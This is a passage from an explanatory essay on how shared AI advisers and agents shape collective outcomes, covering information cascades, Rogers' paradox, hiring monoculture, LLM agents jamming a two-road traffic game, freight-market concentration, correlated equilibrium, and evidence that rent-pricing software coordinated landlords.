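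If the AI is very accurate, the crowd instead ends up wrong exactly as often as the AI. "Very accurate" here means more reliable than two independent signals that agree, which is above 84.5% if each signal is right 70% of the time. Sooner or later, an analyst whose AI prediction contradicts the run breaks it. The others then realise what the AI predicted and follow it from then on. The number of AI users changes how soon this happens but not how often the crowd is right.

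Between those levels, a more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. Once the AI's prediction is known, independent analysts still use their own evidence, and the outcome depends on how many more recommendations it takes to start a cascade. At one level of accuracy, for example, a net two recommendations that agree with the AI start a cascade in its favor, while it takes a net four against the AI to start the opposite cascade. These thresholds are whole numbers, so they jump as the AI's accuracy rises. Just after a jump, a wrong AI prediction is noticeably harder to overturn, but the AI is hardly more accurate.

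In Wang's example, independent evidence is right 70% of the time and 10% of analysts use AI. The chance of a wrong cascade generally falls as the AI improves, but it rises abruptly twice, by 2.9 and 3.8 percentage points. Undoing each rise takes a further improvement of about four or five percentage points in the AI's accuracy. Wang's slides state these results without full proofs. The rises also depend on every analyst knowing the exact accuracies and reasoning perfectly, so they are better evidence that improving the AI can backfire than of where that would happen.

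### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Chatbots learn largely from what people write, and what people write increasingly reflects what chatbots told them. The models so far leave out this loop, because their AI's knowledge comes from outside the crowd. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In its model, everyone starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to. In each round, the AI mixes its previous output with a weighted average of current beliefs, and people mix the AI's output into their own beliefs. The ideal result is the unweighted average of everyone's original evidence.

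Suppose two-thirds of the population belong to a majority group, and people are five times as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group as with a member of the other. Without AI, the majority ends up with 76% of the influence on the final consensus, because its members mostly hear each other. Now suppose everyone gives an AI 20% of the weight when updating their beliefs, and its training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. The majority's influence falls to 69% if the AI keeps 90% of its old output each round, and to 72% if it keeps only 10%. Both figures are closer to the majority's two-thirds share of the population, but the AI that updates faster helps less because it absorbs more of the distortion that had already built up in people's beliefs.

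Nobody knows exactly who talks to whom or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any one choice of training data would improve the consensus for every degree of reliance on AI in each group, and for populations from fairly to extremely segregated. Some choices do if updating is slower than a certain speed, but essentially none does if it is faster. This test is demanding, and an AI that fails it can still be useful in a particular society, as the example shows.

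Correcting the training data is difficult. In the same population, where the majority outnumbers the minority two to one, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight in the training data always makes the consensus worse. Giving the minority more than half the weight can help when the groups are moderately segregated, but it overcorrects when they mix freely and fails when they barely talk to each other.

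In this model, using a separate AI for each topic improves the consensus on every topic, provided each AI learns only from people with first-hand knowledge of its subject. Replacing these AIs with a single general system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic. Much of the specialised systems' advantage comes from the assumption that they already learn from the right people. That assumption would hold for a medical assistant trained on good clinical records, but perhaps not for one trained on whatever a town's residents post about their health.

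Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people gather evidence without effort. If gathering it takes effort, an AI that is easy to consult can also reduce how much evidence people gather. Alan Rogers described this problem in 1988 with a model in which people either learn for themselves or copy someone else.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, sets out a simple version. Suppose the right answer is worth 1, finding it costs 0.2, and copying is free. The right answer has a 1% chance of changing each generation. When nearly everyone finds the answer themselves, copying has a higher payoff because it gives almost the same answers. As more people copy, fewer check what is currently true, and copied answers are more often out of date. The shift towards copying stops when copies are right only 80% of the time, because copying is then worth the same as finding the answer yourself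 (1 − 0.2).

At that point, about 4% of people are still learning for themselves and everyone's average payoff is 0.8, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. The share of people with the right answer has fallen from 100% to 81%, but the effort saved by copying exactly offsets the loss.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI to a simulation of this kind with 1,000 people. Learning alone carried a 5% penalty and worked 66% of the time, while consulting the AI carried no penalty. After each round, the simulation set the AI's accuracy to the population's average. In the long run, average success was 0.58, the same as when people could only learn for themselves. Making it harder to copy other people, which made the AI relatively more attractive, did not change the result.

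The paradox requires a changing world, people who keep switching to whatever works better, and copiers who can't tell a current answer from an outdated one. Le notes that people who check what they copy, and investigate for themselves only when it fails, can raise the average above the old level. It is easy to check whether a line of code runs, but much harder to check a view about which career will be safe in ten years.

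### Several employers with one algorithm

In the examples so far, everyone wanted the same correct answer. Employers also compete, since two firms can't hire the same person for different full-time jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when firms compete this way, a shared algorithm can make the overall result worse, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method and every firm chooses it rationally. The algorithms in the paper are AI agents rather than advisers, because their rankings decide who is hired.

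In a small example, three people apply to two firms, and only one applicant is suitable. The firms choose in random order, and each hires one person. Each firm's own method ranks the suitable applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The shared algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 16% and last 14%.

If both firms use the shared algorithm, they hire its top two choices, and the suitable applicant gets a job 86% of the time. If both use their own methods, the first firm hires that person 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm assesses the remaining two independently and chooses correctly 70% of the time, so the suitable applicant gets a job 88% of the time overall.

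Each firm nevertheless does better by using the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the suitable applicant.

| | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 50.6% | 43% |

Both firms adopt the algorithm and end up at 43% instead of 44%. The suitable applicant would have the best chance of getting a job, 91%, if only one firm adopted it.

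The loss in this example is small, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's result shows what can happen under particular conditions, one of which is that the independent methods are almost as good as the shared one. If the shared algorithm ranked the suitable applicant last only 5% of the time, both firms could use it and find that person 95% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms choose their own sources of advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

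Manish Raghavan has since defended monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, focus mainly on hiring and argue that the usual objections either fail or are indecisive.

The best-known objection to firms sharing a hiring algorithm is that anyone it ranks low will be rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The top-ranked applicant can take only one job, so the next firm has to hire someone else. They also doubt that a shared algorithm is generally worse for disadvantaged groups. A single algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude a whole group, but a group's members can also all narrowly miss out when firms use different algorithms, even if none of the algorithms ranks them at the bottom.

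This reply bears on Kim and colleagues' simulation, in which a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan would say that extra interviews matter little unless they change who gets hired, although they accept that an interview can bring practice and confidence. Their argument depends on a roughly fixed number of places, each filled by one person, as in hiring, university admissions and, to some extent, lending. It doesn't work for film awards, because every jury can honour the same actor.

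Another worry is that a single algorithm gives applicants one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan respond that an applicant facing many algorithms might also game one of them and apply where it is used, and that averaging several scores into one can make real improvement more rewarding than gaming.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously, because separate algorithms together hold more information than a single algorithm of the same quality. But this advantage shrinks when the algorithms' errors are already correlated, and a shared system can combine several sources. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' independent estimates chose the best applicants. Separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the combined version might be impractical to build,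 since someone would still have to gather all the separate estimates.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared adviser can fail to discover which option is better. Suppose a town has two restaurants and the better one has a bad week. A shared adviser that always recommends the restaurant with the higher average rating might stop sending anyone there, and would then get no more evidence to correct its mistake. If ten advisers each learned only from their own users, some would probably keep recommending the better restaurant. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups like these are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

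Hiring limits this problem, because firms that miss out on the favourite candidate have to try someone else. Diners don't have to, and neither do readers choosing books or patients choosing between two common treatments. However, a little variety can be enough. Many platforms deliberately show some options with lower ratings, and people have different tastes or ignore the recommendation. AI agents that always book the top-rated restaurant would remove the variety that comes from users' own choices, unless their developers made them try other places.

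## What happens when good advice stops working because everyone follows it?

A tip that a restaurant is quiet stays true only if few people act on it, whereas the truth of a news story doesn't depend on how many people believe it. When space is limited, an adviser can correctly predict the size of a crowd and then make the prediction false by sharing it with everyone.

The standard example is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that used to have Irish music on Thursdays. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't consult each other, but they know how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home if they expect more.

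A forecast that a bar will be quiet or crowded will be wrong if everyone shares it. If all 100 people who might go expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody does. Suppose everyone predicts the same attendance as last week. After a week with 44 people, all 100 turn up. The week after that, nobody does, and the bar keeps alternating between full and empty.

Arthur simulated a population with more varied habits. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as two weeks ago" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each simulated person a random handful. Each week, everyone acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance went up and down, but its average always settled at 60. If most people kept expecting a crowd, few would come, and the rules that predicted low attendance would start to look accurate. People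 would then switch to those rules and go.

This result requires a reasonable diversity of forecasts, a condition Arthur adds in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later plain-language account. The 1994 paper does not spell out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Since attendance is public, they would also agree on which rule had worked best, so either all 100 people would go or nobody would. Arthur's simulated people received no advice, but a town that asked one chatbot about the bar every Thursday would be in a similar position.

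*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested small versions of this game with groups of three or four AI agents and room for one or two. Smaller models exceeded the limit 53.8% of the time and larger models 72.5%, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. For comparison, three players who each had an independent one-in-three chance of going would exceed a limit of one 25.9% of the time.

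That comparison is rather harsh on the agents. They were told to maximise their own scores, and staying home scored a point only when too many others went. With three players and room for one, it is an equilibrium for each player to decide by tossing a fair coin, and attendance then exceeds the limit half the time. By that standard, the smaller models' result looks ordinary, and only the larger models did clearly badly.

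### Two roads and one warning

A much larger experiment used a road game that is simple enough to calculate exactly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents choose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is 60 minutes with half the drivers and 100 with all of them.

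Let *p* be the share of drivers on the first road. Their trip takes 20 + 80*p* minutes, and everyone else's takes 20 + 80(1 − *p*). Weighting each time by the share of drivers who experience it gives an average of

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 20 + 80(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

Since *p*² + (1 − *p*)² equals ½ + 2(*p* − ½)², the average trip takes

60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes.

Because the imbalance is squared, the average delay rises steeply as the split becomes more uneven. A 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes to the average travel time, while putting everyone on one road adds 40. The delay is the same whichever road is crowded, so a crowd that switches roads every morning loses as much time as one that stays on the same road.

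An even split gives the shortest average trip and is also a Nash equilibrium, so selfishness can't explain a bad outcome here. In the earlier example with one side road, it could, because drivers who looked after themselves put too many cars on that road.

The agents were separate copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, running without its option to reason before answering. Each knew which road it had taken on the past five days and how long the trips took. The prompt asked every agent to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues then varied the daily traffic broadcast:

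- No broadcast.
- Yesterday's travel times on both roads.
- A tip naming the road that was less crowded the day before.
- The same tip, plus a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

They ran each version ten times, for 60 days a run.

| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was quieter the day before | Average trip |
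|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's times | 69% | 71 min |
| Tip | 54% | 64 min |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 min |

Fifty drivers who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes, so the agents did worse than chance with every broadcast.

The first and last rows have almost the same cost for opposite reasons. With no broadcast, nearly every agent chose whichever road had been quieter. In one run, the split went from 29:21 to 2:48 overnight, and most agents then kept switching roads together. With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on one road, leaving the other nearly empty.

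When the split was 47:3, agents on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. Any one of them could have switched and arrived in 26.4 minutes, since the other road would then have had only four cars, so the split was not an equilibrium. But only about 7% of agents changed roads on an average day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the jam never cleared.

Every agent read a warning that others would switch to the quiet road, so almost none switched and the road stayed quiet. In one run, 89% of the agents' written reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Such reasons may not reflect how a model reached its choice, but they fit its behaviour. In smaller groups given the same warning, the few agents that took the quiet road usually went back to the jammed road the next day.

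More information did not reliably help. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the warning, the average trip fell from 95 to 86 minutes, though most agents still avoided the faster road. Adding the same times to the plain tip raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes. With the tip alone, about half the agents took the quieter road, which is the ideal share. The travel times made the tip more convincing, and 82% took that road.

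The jam also depended on agents continuing to receive the message. In some runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times on day 31. Nearly every agent immediately moved to the empty road and jammed it. The swings then shrank, and within a few days the average trip was about 70 minutes. When the researchers instead replaced travel times with the tip and warning, no agent chose the quieter road on the first day. Trips were shorter when about a quarter of the agents got the warning and the rest got travel times than when all or none got the warning.

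Other models showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Even when they saw the plain tip, only about a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents took the quieter road. The warning halved that share and lengthened the average trip by roughly three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these runs met the researchers' full definition of a frozen crowd, which requires a large imbalance, little switching and the same crowded road for at least ten days.

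Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut the average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, and no run froze. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. Without reasoning, it leaned towards avoidance but did not freeze. At its default reasoning setting, it froze in all ten runs, including the five with no warning. It may have inferred that others would follow the tip without needing the warning.

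### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online and put them in 12 groups of 20. Participants played for 40 days and earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and the other six saw the tip and warning. The latter groups did receive a shared recommendation, but it came from a fixed traffic notice rather than a chatbot they could question.

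All 12 human groups stayed close to an even split. Their average trip took 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about what 20 people would average if each tossed a coin. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes respectively. The researchers tested the agents and the people at different times and with different incentives, so the direction of the gaps is more informative than their exact size.

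People achieved this by reacting to the notice in different ways, not by ignoring it. Of the 119 who saw the tip and warning and answered a questionnaire afterwards, 96 said the notice had influenced them moderately or strongly. Thirty-eight said they usually took the faster-looking road, while 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected others to switch.

Their choices varied in the same way. On average, people followed the tip 51% of the time, but some followed it nearly always and others hardly ever. These habits lasted, since a person's behaviour in the first half of the game strongly predicted their behaviour in the second. Among the GPT agents, 98 out of 100 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 11 out of 120 people. Differences in habit could plausibly explain the even split, as they did in Arthur's simulation. Ezaki and colleagues did not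 isolate the effect of these differences, so learning during the game may also have contributed.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, in 24 groups that all received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| Group | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
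| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They followed the tip 65% of the time with five agents in the group, 83% with ten and 91% with 15. They didn't need to know whom they were playing with, because it was enough to leave the slow road and stay on the fast one. In groups where a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed on average that 63% were.

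In the groups with 15 agents, the five people could do little more to balance the roads. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' trips last 80 minutes and the people's last 40, which is very close to what happened. The group average of 71 minutes was lower than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but most of the benefit went to the people. If the agents had been choosing roads for clients, those clients would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves.

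The researchers filled the groups that needed more people first, so the type of group participants joined depended partly on when they arrived. This weakens the evidence that the number of agents caused the differences, though the pattern appeared in every block of groups they compared.

### How many followers make a jam

The frozen jams came from agents making their own choices rather than people taking advice, so uptake was 100%. The cost formula can give a rough estimate of the effect of lower uptake.

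Suppose a share *u* of a large population follows an adviser that sends them all to the same road, and everyone else chooses at random. The share on that road is *u* + (1 − *u*)/2, which is *u*/2 above an even split, so the average trip takes 60 + 40*u*² minutes. If the others instead learn to take the quieter road, as people did in the mixed groups, they can keep the roads balanced until *u* passes 50%.

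| Uptake | Average trip if the others choose at random | Average trip if the others adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.6 min | 60 min |
| 50% | 70 min | 60 min |
| 75% | 82.5 min | 70 min |
| 100% | 100 min | 100 min |

At 20% uptake, the harm would be hard to notice. It grows with the square of uptake if people who don't follow the advice don't adapt, but if they do, it stays at zero until half the population follows the advice and then rises quickly. Adaptation also changes who is harmed. At 75% uptake, followers take 80 minutes and everyone else takes 40, so followers would have a good reason to stop following the advice. The GPT agents never stopped following it, which is perhaps the main reason not to treat their result as a forecast for commuters.

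The game also leaves out much of real traffic. It has two identical roads, and drivers learn their travel time immediately. The prompts told the agents to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess each other. A chatbot user who asks for the quickest route might never consider that others are asking too.

### Scarce jobs and university places

Jobs and university places are scarce too, but when too many people apply for the same ones, the result is rejection rather than delay. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm example showed a small loss when both firms used the same hiring algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied markets with many firms and many applicants.

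In their model, every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate. Without monoculture, each firm makes its own estimate, with independent errors. A firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle where firms exactly fill their places.

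Suppose 25 firms have equal numbers of places, with enough in total for half the applicants. Applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and each applicant ranks the firms in their own order. The model gives these chances for a strong applicant (true value 0.8) and a weak one (0.3).

| | One shared estimate | 25 separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
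| Strong applicant gets a place | 80% | almost 100% |
| Strong applicant gets their first choice | 80% | 34% |
| Weak applicant gets a place | 30% | 0% |

One unlucky error in a shared estimate shuts a strong applicant out everywhere, but with 25 separate estimates that applicant is almost certain to get at least one lucky score. Weak applicants get lucky scores too, but the firms' cutoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.96, which only people with a fairly high true value can reach. Peng and Garg prove that if extreme errors are rare enough, separate estimates eventually pick out exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even if each estimate is poor.

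Applicants might still prefer the shared estimate. Anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, and so gets their first choice. The shared estimate gives the strong applicant in the table an 80% chance of their first choice and a 20% chance of no job. Without it, they would almost certainly get a job, but probably not their first choice. The same number of applicants are left without a place either way, as in Hedden and Raghavan's argument.

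A shared estimate also removes the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sends 15 applications gets 15 chances at a lucky score if firms judge separately, but only one if they share an estimate. This matters for American university admissions, where an application can cost up to $100. Pupils who submitted 15 or more applications through the main shared application system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

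In this model, the shared algorithm guides firms or universities. Applicants already know which firms they prefer. Peng and Garg leave to future work the case where applicants are unsure and need advice. If one chatbot told every applicant that the same firm was best, that firm's cutoff would rise and most of those who took the advice would have to settle for another employer. How much this would hurt them depends on whether they had also applied elsewhere.

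The model also assumes that the market matches candidates to firms smoothly, so no firm wastes time on candidates who go elsewhere. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, an algorithm advises firms by giving them all the same scores, and each firm then chooses whom to interview. The firms must choose at the same time, and each can interview only a limited number of people.

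For example, suppose two firms can each interview one person. The top candidate has a 90% chance of being good enough for both firms, and the next has a 60% chance. If both firms interview the top candidate, they make 0.9 hires between them on average, and each has a 45% chance of getting her. A firm that switched to the second candidate would raise its own chance to 60%, and the two firms together would average 1.5 hires.

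In the full model, firms that think ahead in this way spread out on their own. One firm might interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants, skipping the second tenth to avoid competition. When each firm can interview only a small share of applicants, the equilibrium is almost as good as a central planner's assignment. Compared with every firm chasing the top scores, total hiring rises nearly in proportion to the number of firms.

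To do this, a firm needs to know how many others are after the same candidate. Baek and colleagues show that the firm's own hiring record is a poor guide, because it might take hundreds of observations to tell which of two groups of applicants is the better one to pursue. They conclude that a hiring platform would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each candidate. Their result is theoretical, and they did not test whether real recruiters would use the information.

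### When prices rise and suppliers fill up

Markets can relieve crowding in ways the two-road game can't. When a popular supplier raises its price or runs out of capacity, its customers have to look elsewhere. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated this in a freight market where 50 companies each needed one load moved every day for 30 days. AI agents chose among 20 haulage firms for the companies rather than advising them.

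Each agent saw the hauliers' prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialities, and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked haulier with room left that day. If all three were full, the load did not move. Hauliers that turned work away raised their prices for the next day, and only hauliers that carried loads received new reviews.

On the first day, the three most popular hauliers received an average of 79% of first choices. In the default version, which used an OpenAI model, the favourite received between 14 and 37 of the 50 requests across runs. Models from Anthropic and Google favoured the same haulier when given the same list. All the agents used one prompt template and differed only in priorities such as cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the first day as a worst case, since real companies would set up their agents differently.

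In the default version, the top three hauliers' share then fell during the first week and settled at about 42%, still more than twice the 18% that random choice would have produced. In one run, the first-day favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12%. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite's share fell more slowly but ended at a similar level. The capacity limit caused most of the shift to other hauliers, and prices mainly affected how quickly it happened.

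This also gave newcomers a chance. A reliable haulier that started with four reviews and a poor rating of 0.25 carried 81 loads and finished the month with a rating of 0.84, close to its true reliability of 0.90. But the correction also raised the average price companies paid to move freight from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit, and halved their surplus, meaning what a delivery was worth to them minus what they paid.

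Demand ended up about equally concentrated whether agents saw live customer ratings, ratings frozen on the first day or each haulier's true reliability, so better ratings did not spread it. By the end, the top three hauliers received about a third of first choices in some simulated markets and more than 60% in others. Most of that variation came from which hauliers were in the market. In this simulation, however, a haulier's reliability did not affect whether a load arrived, so accurate ratings could matter more in a real market.

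The number of options made a larger difference. When each OpenAI agent saw a random selection of ten or fewer hauliers, concentration stayed low, partly because the favourite was missing from many lists. Concentration rose sharply when the lists grew to 15. Google's model showed the same pattern, but with Anthropic's model concentration stayed low regardless of list length.

Showing how much capacity each haulier had left that day was the most effective change. It cut the top three hauliers' final share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the companies' surplus. Agents that chose later in the day could see that the favourite was filling up, so the first-day crush never formed. Dividing the companies among the three AI developers' models had no clearly detectable effect, which is unsurprising because all three models favoured the same haulier.

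## Can a shared adviser coordinate people who never made an agreement?

An adviser that gives every driver the same tip can jam a road, but it could instead send different drivers to different roads. In the game with 50 drivers and two identical roads, it could pick 25 drivers at random for the first road and send the rest to the second. Every trip would take 60 minutes. A driver who disobeyed would be the 26th car on the other road and take 61.6 minutes, so each driver would do best to follow the advice. The drivers would not have to speak to each other or agree on anything.

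Robert Aumann introduced the game-theory concept of *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. In such an equilibrium, an adviser draws a joint plan at random and tells each person only their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying as long as the others obey.

### A bridge with room for one car

Two drivers reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same time, and each can yield or go. The table gives one driver's payoff, using the numbers from Aumann's example.

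| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 6 | 2 |
| You go | 7 | 0 (crash) |

Without an adviser, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and gets 7, while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, both choose at random. If the other driver yields with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from yielding and 7*q* from going. The two are equal when *q* is 2/3. Each driver then gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average, and they crash one time in nine.

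Now suppose an adviser picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver to yield or go. The average payoff rises to (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, and obeying pays whichever instruction a driver hears:

- A driver who hears "go" knows that the other has heard "yield". Going pays 7 and yielding pays 6.
- A driver who hears "yield" can't tell what the other has heard, and both instructions are equally likely. Yielding pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

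This works only because each driver hears just their own instruction. A driver who knew that both had heard "yield" would choose to go and so get 7 instead of 6. For the same reason, the adviser can't tell both drivers to yield every time, although they would then get 6 each.

| How the drivers decide | Average payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses at random | 4.67 | 11% |
| A traffic light lets one driver go | 4.5 | 0% |
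| Adviser draws the three safe outcomes equally | 5 | 0% |
| Adviser has both yield half the time, and otherwise lets one go | 5.25 | 0% |

The last row shows the best outcome an adviser can give both drivers equally, because a driver told to yield is then exactly indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

A chatbot that advised each driver in a separate conversation, with an independent draw for each, would not achieve this. Under the adviser's equal draw, each driver hears "yield" two-thirds of the time, and independent draws with those odds would reproduce the first row, including the crashes. To do better, the chatbot would have to link the two conversations or base both answers on something they share, such as the time and the direction of travel.

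How many drivers follow the advice also matters. Suppose drivers who ignore it always go. A driver told to go should then do so only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other driver is following the advice. If the chance is lower, yielding is safer whatever the adviser recommends.

### Two landlords and one pricing adviser

The bridge plan affects only the two people it advises, but when sellers coordinate on prices, their customers pay more. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings, and each can charge a low or a high rent. The table gives one landlord's monthly profit in thousands of dollars.

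| | Rival charges low rent | Rival charges high rent |
|---|---|---|
| You charge low rent | 10 | 14 |
| You charge high rent | 7 | 12 |

Both landlords would earn more if both charged the high rent than if both charged the low rent, but each earns more by charging the low rent, whatever the other does. If they set rents only once and knew these figures, no adviser's plan could persuade them to charge more.

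An adviser might still succeed, for two reasons. First, landlords set rents repeatedly, so one who undercuts a rival gains $2,000 this month but could lose $2,000 in every later month if the rival cuts rent too. Second, landlords don't know the figures in the table. They may follow a high recommendation because they believe it is the most profitable rent for their own building, without thinking about their rivals.

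People can coordinate if they share a signal and have a reason to follow it, but the result isn't necessarily desirable. If both landlords charge the high rent, they gain $4,000 a month between them. Their tenants pay for it, and some people go without a flat they would have taken at the lower rent.

### The evidence from rents

Since the early 2000s, American landlords have used software that recommends rents. The main supplier is RealPage, a Texas company whose products include YieldStar and AI Revenue Management. The software is an AI adviser rather than an agent because a property manager chooses whether to accept or review each recommendation. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations.

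The most detailed study is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026). They searched old surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. They then matched this to annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings in the data used pricing software, as did all 20 of the largest management companies.

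Higher rents alone would not show coordination, because good software might just detect a rise in demand sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out where the predictions of the two explanations differ.

| | If software only tracks demand | If software coordinates its users |
|---|---|---|
| Users compared with other landlords in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
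| Users compared with other landlords in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move together | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

The first row supports the harmless explanation. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery they charged more and had more empty flats, which fits either explanation.

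The third row points towards coordination. Users charged higher rents and had more empty flats where more neighbouring buildings used the same software. Strong local demand would also raise rents, but it should fill buildings too. The number of neighbours using a competing product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), made no detectable difference to YieldStar's users, and the number using YieldStar made none to LRO's. But this comparison can't rule out that costs also rose in neighbourhoods where adoption was spreading.

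To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of renters' choices in ten cities. They estimated that a 1% rent rise at a typical building would reduce demand for its flats by about 3.3%, but a 1% rise at all the buildings in the data would reduce demand for them by only 1.3%, because renters would have fewer alternatives. A landlord maximising only its own profit should set rents using the first figure, while a group maximising joint profit would account for the smaller fall in demand when all its members raise rents.

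Rents from 2009 to 2017 were better explained by users of the same product pricing for joint profit than by each pricing for its own profit. The test statistics were 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage, where anything above 1.96 is statistically significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, but the test for full coordination among all its customers after the purchase was inconclusive. Rents also did not rise measurably more in places where the purchase most reduced competition between the two products. That could mean there was no coordination to extend, or that RealPage had not yet joined the two systems, as its own statements suggest.

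Calder-Wang and Kim put the effect of coordination at about $25 a month per flat in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although they report $1.5 billion. They think their estimate is probably a lower bound, since landlords without the software may also raise rents when their competitors do.

These figures depend heavily on estimates of how renters respond to price. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimated the cost of coordination, but it doesn't independently confirm them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) shows that the White House report took its demand figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. In that version, demand fell by 4.8% when one building raised its rent by 1% and by 1.9%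 when all of them did. Both estimates have since dropped by about a third.

An article from the trade publisher PYMNTS uses work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. When nearly every flat in a city is full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals, who have almost no empty flats to offer. The article adds that a landlord may leave a flat empty for a while to wait for a better-paying tenant. This could explain why landlords who use the software have more empty flats in a boom, but it doesn't obviously explain why they have even more when more of their neighbours use it too.

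### How rents could rise without a plan

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code, so they can't say how coordination would have come about. They note that RealPage could have designed the algorithm to maximize joint profit, but they also list ways coordination could happen by accident.

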